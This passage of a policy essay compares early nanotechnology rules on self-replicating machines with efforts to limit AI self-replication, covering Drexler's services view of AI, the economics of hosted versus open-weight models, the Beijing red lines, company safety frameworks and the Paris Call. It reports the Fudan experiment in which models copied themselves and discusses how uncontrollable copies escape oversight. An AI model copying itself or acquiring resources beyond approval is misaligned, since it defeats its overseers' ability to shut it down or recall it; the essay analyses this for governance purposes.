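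Shah suggested Drexler would answer that such an agent couldn't take over the world, because it wouldn't be much more capable than the services around it. Dai replied that, if so, Drexler wouldn't have needed to discuss defenses against agents at such length. Shah didn't fully accept the answer either. He expected a single agent to do better than a collection of services at most tasks, because AI systems trained as a whole have tended to beat systems that people assembled from parts.

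Dai also objected to treating the remaining danger mainly as a matter of how people choose to use AI. Drexler had described the danger of nanotechnology in similar terms in 2004, when he shifted his warning from laboratory accidents to deliberate misuse. Dai thought AI was likely to worsen people's existing weaknesses, for example by changing their circumstances faster than they could adapt.

Drexler thought weak demand would probably not be enough to prevent dangerous agents. One of his chapters is called "AGI agents offer no compelling value" (AGI is artificial general intelligence), but in it he predicted that somebody would probably build them anyway, because so many people want to, unless others took active steps to stop them. He and Phoenix had similarly argued that manufacturers had no use for runaway replicators, but still wanted to prohibit them.

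### What developers built

Drexler returned to the subject in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, an essay from around the start of 2026, and argued that AI had developed as he expected. Developers combine several models and tools into larger systems, most so-called agents work on particular tasks, and a model normally stays the same after training. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark, credits him with realizing before ChatGPT that people would first encounter powerful AI as a set of services, which is a fair description of how most people use it.

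Drexler was less accurate about how developers would make the services. In 2019 he expected them to combine specialized systems, but a single language model can now translate, write code, answer medical questions and make plans. A translation service may therefore run on a model that could also direct an agent to rent a server. By 2023 he accepted that language models had made general agents easier to build than he had thought, and that people would probably build them.

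Today's agents also look a lot like Dai's sketch. A language model makes the plan, the software around it carries out the steps, and the internet provides most of what the agent needs.

McCluskey had suggested that if developers had to give AI systems broad goals to compete, it would be a warning sign that the risks were high and that something was wrong with Drexler's model. He put software that waits for a command, produces a result and returns to its earlier state at one extreme, and an agent designed to maximize a company's stock price at the other. A coding agent falls between them. It works on the job a customer gives it and then stops, but it may take thousands of steps that nobody specified.

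Drexler thought no clear line separates safe services from unsafe agents, but McCluskey expected that developers could agree on one. Until they do, the warning sign isn't much use, because companies can broaden their systems' goals gradually without clearly crossing a line.

### Hosting pays, up to a point

An AI's ability to copy itself depends less on how broad its goals are than on whether it can get access to its own weights. Commercial incentives partly favor restricting that access. A company that hosts its model can charge for every use, keep the weights from competitors, and cut off customers who don't pay. It would want these advantages even if it had no concern about self-replication.

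Hosting can also be cheaper, for much the same reason that machines in a nanofactory benefit from sharing one chemical plant. By Hintze's estimate, renting a high-end chip costs $50 to $100 a day. A customer who uses it for only one hour still pays for all 24. A provider that fills the other 23 hours with other customers can cover its rental cost by charging about $2 to $4 an hour. Even if the provider doubles that price to make a profit, the customer pays less than a tenth of what it would cost to rent the chip for the day.

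That advantage disappears for a customer who keeps the chip busy all day, because there are no idle hours to share. Such a customer can avoid paying the provider's profit margin by running a good enough open-weight model. Agents will make such customers more common, since a company can leave them working through the night.

The Record reported on this trend in November 2026, in "US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen". The Republican chairs of two House committees had found American companies adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, capable and easy to customize. Their examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairmen called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They wanted to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure,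 and to build up American open models.

Switching to American models might reduce Chinese influence, but it wouldn't help contain an AI that copies itself, because nobody can recall those models either.

Customers have other good reasons to prefer open weights. They can keep their data on their own computers, and no provider can raise the price or withdraw the model. A hosted model makes the customer dependent on the provider. In a nanofactory, the molecular machines depend on the factory they are fastened inside, but the factory's owner can buy chemicals from anyone. Hosting is therefore more like Phoenix and Treder's factory that requires permission, whose owner had a reason to want the controls removed.

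The incentive to host is also strongest for developers with the best models. A company that is behind may attract more users by giving its weights away. One such release is enough to make a capable model available to everyone, even if all other companies keep theirs hosted. The most capable models will probably stay hosted for as long as their owners have a clear lead. Market incentives won't keep slightly weaker models hosted, and Zhou and Freeman found that even small models could already do many of the steps of self-replication.

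### Rules for AI

In a short chapter of *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler thought interim safety guidelines for AI should place little burden on researchers, explain why existing work was safe, and get developers and safety researchers used to writing rules together. The Foresight group had also started with rules that burdened almost nobody. But Drexler doesn't mention the Foresight Guidelines in the chapter, even though he attended the workshop that produced their first draft.

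The closest counterpart to the guidelines came from a March 2024 meeting in Beijing, part of a series called the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Chinese and Western scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, agreed on several red lines. One ruled out any AI that can make copies of itself, or make itself more capable, unless people explicitly approve the step and help carry it out. This covered both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. The scientists cited scientific cooperation during the Cold War as a precedent but didn't mention the Foresight Guidelines.

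Like the Foresight rule of June 2000, the Beijing rule covers what a system is able to do, even if the system never does it. By requiring human assistance as well as approval, the scientists were in effect asking for a dependent design, one that cannot finish the job alone.

AI systems broke this rule within nine months, at least on a literal reading. In the Fudan experiment of December 2024, the researchers told the systems to copy themselves, which counts as approval, but nobody helped with the copying. The Foresight group never had to decide how to respond to a laboratory's report that its machine had broken the group's guidelines.

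In September 2025, more than 200 public figures launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026. The organizers gave self-replication without human authorization as an example but left governments to choose the limits. A few employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed, but the companies did not. The call doesn't mention the Foresight Guidelines. In early December 2026, governments still had not agreed on such limits.

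The leading companies' safety frameworks set out which abilities require stronger precautions. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, called for stronger security once a model showed early signs of being able to replicate. In October 2024 the company replaced this trigger with a checkpoint that led only to more testing. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, had a threshold for models that could acquire resources and run more copies of themselves on rented hardware, but the company dropped it in the February 2025 version. OpenAI's April 2025 framework listed autonomous replication as a subject for research, not as an ability that triggers safeguards.

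These changes are defensible, because a model that could automate AI research or break into well-defended computers would trigger precautions under other thresholds, and those abilities may matter more than self-replication. Still, the companies gave self-replication less weight in the same years that tests showed models getting better at it. The Foresight group, by contrast, made its rule on replicators stricter in 2004, when nobody was close to building one.

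The newest agreement is the Paris Call, which French President Emmanuel Macron announced on November 9, 2026. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it, along with ten companies and four civil society groups. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026) says Macron wants independent public assessments of advanced models, faster alerts about serious incidents, and accountability for developers.

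*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the signers promised shutdown mechanisms, shared alerts, and outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the agreement lacks enforcement power. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Their absence matters because, as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) states, no state, company or international organization "can solely manage all these risks".

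The promise of shutdown mechanisms comes closest to a commitment to dependent designs. OpenAI and Anthropic can keep it fairly easily for their hosted models. But Mistral AI and Hugging Face also signed. Mistral publishes the weights of some of its models, and Hugging Face runs a website where people download model weights. Either company can take down a download page, but it can't shut down the copies on other people's computers.

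| Rules | Who signed | Did the leading builders sign? | What they forbid | Who checks | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight Guidelines | A few supporters, including Zyvex | There were no builders yet | Replicators able to copy themselves in the open; later, nearly all autonomous replicators | Developers score themselves | Nothing fixed; the drafters hoped for higher insurance premiums and lost funding |
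| Beijing statement | Individual scientists and policy experts | Not as companies | AI able to copy or improve itself without human approval and assistance | Nobody yet | None |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Public figures and organizations | Some employees, but not the companies | Left to governments | Left to governments | Left to governments |
| Company frameworks | Each company adopts its own | Yes | No common limit on self-replication | Mostly the company itself | Reputation, and possible fines in California |
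| Paris Call | Six states, ten companies, four civil society groups | OpenAI and Anthropic, but not Google or Meta | No common limit | Outside testers, "where appropriate" | No common limit to breach |

The Beijing scientists wrote a definite rule against self-replication, but no leading AI company has signed it. The companies have accepted frameworks and the Paris Call, which contain no such rule. One would expect this if the rule would hurt their business. Zyvex could endorse the Foresight Guidelines without changing a product, but an AI company that accepted the Beijing rule might have to withdraw agents it already sells.

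A 2025 California law lets the state fine a large AI developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework. But each developer writes its own framework, so it can also avoid the fine by promising less.

### Lessons from the other kind of nanotechnology

In 2023 Andrew Maynard and Sean Dudley published a commentary in *Nature Nanotechnology* on what AI could learn from nanotechnology, and summarized it for The Conversation. Maynard had co-chaired a US government working group on nanotechnology's environmental and health effects in the early 2000s. At the time, people in the field feared a backlash like the one against genetically modified crops. Protesters opposed nanotechnology, and extremists carried out a bombing campaign against researchers.

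Maynard and Dudley think the field succeeded because it brought in educators, activists and policymakers as well as scientists. They found AI policymaking much more exclusive. The White House consulted company executives, and the Senate heard mostly from technical experts.

This history covers materials that companies were already selling, not Drexler's machines. Maynard and Dudley mention gray goo only as an early fear and don't mention the Foresight Guidelines. They praise the 2003 nanotechnology law for bringing more people into the discussion. The law also ordered a study of self-replicating machines, but the committee assigned to it concentrated on other risks, so broad participation doesn't guarantee that anyone will look at an unlikely danger.

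Their method also works best when people can correct mistakes. If a new coating turns out to be toxic, regulators can measure the harm and take it off the market, and the next round of consultation can produce a better rule. But a developer that publishes the weights of a model that can copy itself can't take them back. An agreement among all the other developers wouldn't make up for one that refused to join, because its model would be available to all of them.

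Maynard and Dudley's advice is more useful for deciding who should control an AI that does depend on outside permission. Engineers can design a chip that stops when its license expires, but they have no special authority to decide who issues the license or whether a hospital gets an exemption. Foreign governments, hospitals and small companies would be subject to the issuer's decisions, and they are more likely to accept those decisions if they help write the rules before the chips are installed.
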